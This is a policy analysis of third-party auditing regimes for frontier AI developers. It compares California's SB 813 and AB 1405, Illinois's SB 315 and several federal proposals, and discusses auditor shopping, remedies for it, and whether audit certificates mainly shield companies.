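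An audit can also go out of date within days. The proposal would therefore tie each certificate to a particular model, its safeguards and how customers use it, and would suspend or downgrade the certificate after any important change. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The scheme will not work without agreed criteria for what auditors should check, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed and widely accepted criteria exist yet.

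### From regulatory markets to SB 813

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, whom Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* calls a key architect of regulatory markets. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what results it wanted, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete on price and method, and could update their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The government would supervise them and revoke the licences of those that failed.

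This works best when the government can count the results, such as the number of crashes per million miles for self-driving cars. Catastrophes are too rare for that. If a lax regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 90% chance of no catastrophes in ten years (0.99¹⁰). With a strict regulator and a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be 99%. The government could hardly tell the two regulators apart from their records, so it would have to inspect their methods, which requires the expertise it wanted them to provide.

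California tried to turn the idea into law with SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The first dealt with occupational therapists' patient records, but legislators replaced it with a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and applications.

Certification would originally have given developers a strong legal benefit in lawsuits, such as one brought by a patient after a certified medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. Legislators later weakened that benefit.

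- In the first version on AI, certification was an affirmative defence, so the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the chatbot had been certified when the patient was injured.
- In the next version, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. That would be difficult, because most of the evidence would be inside the company.
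- Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and the court weighs it with the other evidence.

The final rule is the fairest to the patient, who didn't choose the auditor and couldn't see its work. It also gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit, because a good report no longer protects them legally, though it can still impress customers or insurers.

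Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. An IVO can't depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. It may charge that company a normal market fee if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

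The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, or to publish the report if they do. IVOs must send the state a yearly account of their methods and funding, but it need not include what they found at any company, so the public might never learn the results of an audit.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out "covered" audits. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition doesn't seem to include tests of dangerous abilities that no state law requires, so METR could probably continue those tests without registering.

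### Are there enough auditors?

Industry groups had opposed both bills. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wanted auditors to have professional certification, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards, and to face legal consequences for negligence. These demands are reasonable, and critics of the industry make some of them too. But they are a partly circular argument for delay, because few firms will train AI auditors while hardly anyone has to hire one.

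The Chamber also objected to an earlier plan for a seven-member commission that would have written AI safety standards. It doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and relies on working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This membership brings in more expertise, but it also gives developers a role in writing the criteria for their own auditors.

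TechNet, a trade association, worried that state rules would conflict, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut had a pilot programme. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint. A company that had to commission a different audit in every state would waste money and the time of scarce experts. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements.

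Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. California legislators have removed audit requirements from several bills. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results sent to the attorney general. Bills on health software and companion chatbots had similar requirements. In July 2026 two new chatbot bills with yearly audits were still before the legislature. Newsom has since issued an order, on 18 September, asking state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification.

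### Illinois makes audits compulsory

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act follows the same model but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Neither law requires an audit. Illinois adopted much of the same model in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. New York had initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

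Illinois's audit requirement applies from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer chooses an auditor with proven competence in frontier AI safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. It isn't clear whether a firm with business ties as close as Accenture's to Anthropic would qualify.

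The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe the audit's methods, the company's internal controls, the auditor's conflicts of interest and any significant departure from the law. The lead auditor must sign the report, which may improve the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite research which found that requiring signatures improved the results of financial audits.

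| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who audits | Who sees the report | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | An IVO or registered auditor that the company chooses | No duty to publish | The audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A qualified third party that the developer chooses | The public and state officials get a redacted copy | The attorney general can seek penalties |
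| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Yes, twice a year | A federally licensed IVO that the developer retains | A federal centre gets the results; the public gets combined findings | The centre can refer the case to the US attorney general |

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework. If a company promises not to release a model unless its safeguards stop 99% of attacks in a named test, an auditor can check the records and rerun the test. But SaferAI found that many frameworks are too vague to audit this way. A strict audit could even encourage companies to write vaguer ones, unless the state objects.

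The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but detailed ones don't yet exist for AI audits. SB 315 doesn't specify an assurance level, so one developer might hire a team for months while another pays for a few weeks of reading documents, and both could publish a report that found substantial compliance. California's criteria for IVOs might help Illinois developers recognize a competent auditor, but they are due on the same day the first Illinois audit requirements begin.

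Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to commission the audit is a violation, so a developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine about as large as the price of an AAL-2 audit. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue. The maximum EU fine for refusing access is 3% of revenue, which would be 100 times as large.

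Publicity may be the stronger sanction, because the Illinois law requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But officials also get only the redacted copy, whereas a company that signs the EU's code sends the AI Office an almost complete Model Report. The developer must keep the unredacted version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could ask for it. The law does not automatically halt a release after a bad audit.

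### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration has opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, and many companies would prefer a single federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline IVOs that broke the rules. Large developers would have to give their IVO unredacted documents and access to staff. Fathom, which has campaigned for IVOs from the start, praised the draft as "real accountability paired with due process". By September federal legislation had stalled, according to MLex (2026).

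Three newer proposals rely more directly on the government, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules such as Illinois's audit requirement.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance.
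- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A bad result could therefore stop a release, which no American audit law allows now.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

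Government evaluators would have an advantage over the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company couldn't decline to invite them back. But government evaluators would depend on the administration in office, as the troubles of the US testing centre show. A private auditor with a legal right of access might be better protected from politicians, but only if the company couldn't replace it.

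Anthropic published its own plan in June, which would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the company, and publish a review of the report and any redactions. It could generally publish anything except confidential details. By October, Anthropic was defending its right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before. A law like the June plan would apparently forbid that practice, which is a good reason not to leave the terms to each company.

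### What happens when the developer can choose

Auditor shopping means looking for an auditor who will give the desired answer. Suppose three auditors each fail an unsafe system 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer hires one at random, the system has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can hire all three and show only the best result, the system fails only when all three auditors fail it. This happens 51% of the time (0.8³), so the system passes 49% of the time. With five auditors, it would pass 67% of the time.

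Three AAL-1 audits would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at the estimated prices, which a large developer could easily afford. The main limits are time and the small number of auditors.

Assuming that the auditors' errors are independent favours the shopper. If all three auditors ran identical tests and made identical mistakes, the system's chance of passing would still be 20% after a second and third audit. Common standards therefore make shopping less useful, but they also mean that one blind spot can affect every auditor, which is a reason to leave auditors some freedom over methods.

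A developer that knows the auditors' reputations can hire the most lenient one instead of hiring several. If three auditors catch an unsafe system 95%, 80% and 50% of the time, the system would pass half the time with the most lenient auditor, compared with 25% of the time on average with one chosen at random. Over the years, the lenient auditor would also win the most business, which would give the others a reason to be less strict.

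Illinois's duty to publish applies once a developer receives a report, so it should prevent developers from collecting several reports and publishing only the favorable ones. But a developer that learns an audit is going badly might end the contract before the auditor finishes, then hire someone else.

### Four possible cures

A regulator could assign the auditor instead of letting the developer choose. If the assignment were random, the unsafe system in the first example would again have a 20% chance of passing. There is good evidence for a similar arrangement from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would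 recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment achieved alone. A judgement about an AI company's safety is also much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which anyone can repeat with a meter.

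The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that some proposals go further and would have a single independent or semi-independent body do the testing. Developers could no longer shop among auditors. But no rival would be able to notice the body's mistakes, and much would depend on whether companies or the public controlled it.

A plan in Tech Policy Press would pool fees from AI companies so that an assessor's next payment would not depend on its verdict. Leading companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose the assessors, pay them, and move them to a different company after a set period. The plan is inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association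 to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into a system that now certifies cars and medical devices.

At 2025 levels of capital spending, each company would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Even $10 million would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits, so the plan could support much more auditing than happens now. Rotating assessors would help keep them from becoming too familiar with a company, though each new assessor would have to spend time learning how the company works.

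The comparison with boilers is weaker on incentives. A boiler explosion destroyed the owner's brewery, so owners wanted strict inspectors. Much of the harm from an AI system could fall on strangers, and a developer might prefer a lenient assessor if it didn't expect to pay for that harm. The plan acknowledges that liability laws are needed to give companies the right incentive. It also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding. The Forum's members would then need to give up any say over who runs the fund.

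Brundage and colleagues would require that payment for AAL-3 audits come from outside the audited company, and they wanted progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. They doubt that a simple limit on each client's share of an auditor's income would be enough. Accountants often treat getting 10% or 15% of their income from one client as a warning sign. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each, and there are few other frontier developers it could take on as clients.

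The cheapest remedy is probably to make developers disclose every audit, registering each one when it begins and explaining any that end early. In the first example, the unsafe system would have only a 10% chance of passing at least two of the three audits, and less than a 1% chance of passing all three. Hiring more auditors would then make it harder to hide a problem. A developer with a safe system could still seek a second opinion after a mistaken failure, and readers would see both results. California or Illinois could add this rule without having to finance a fund or hire staff to assign auditors.

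Legal liability would give auditors a financial reason to avoid careless approvals. It needs limits because the possible damage far exceeds the audit fee. An auditor that thought it had a one in 1,000 chance of missing a flaw that caused $1 billion in damage would face an expected cost of $1 million, more than the price of an AAL-1 audit. Without limits, small nonprofits would leave the field or go bankrupt after the first large claim. A cap on damages, compulsory insurance or liability only for serious negligence would reduce this risk while keeping some of the incentive. Regulators can also withdraw an auditor's right to practise, as SB 813 allows for IVOs.

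### Whom a certificate protects

Critics of the industry fear that audits will mainly shield companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of rules too narrow to change behaviour. Early versions of SB 813 justify the concern because they would have let a developer choose and pay its certifier, and an injured person would have had to overcome the certificate in court. Companies also choose their regulators under regulatory markets, so any legal benefit makes a lenient regulator more valuable to them.

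An audit may also leave out important harms. The framework that Illinois auditors will check concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot gave 1,000 people bad medical advice in separate conversations and each was seriously hurt, the harm would probably fall outside that definition. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a wider range of risks, including ordinary errors that harm users, addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. A developer could pass its annual audit under the Illinois law without anyone checking for these risks.
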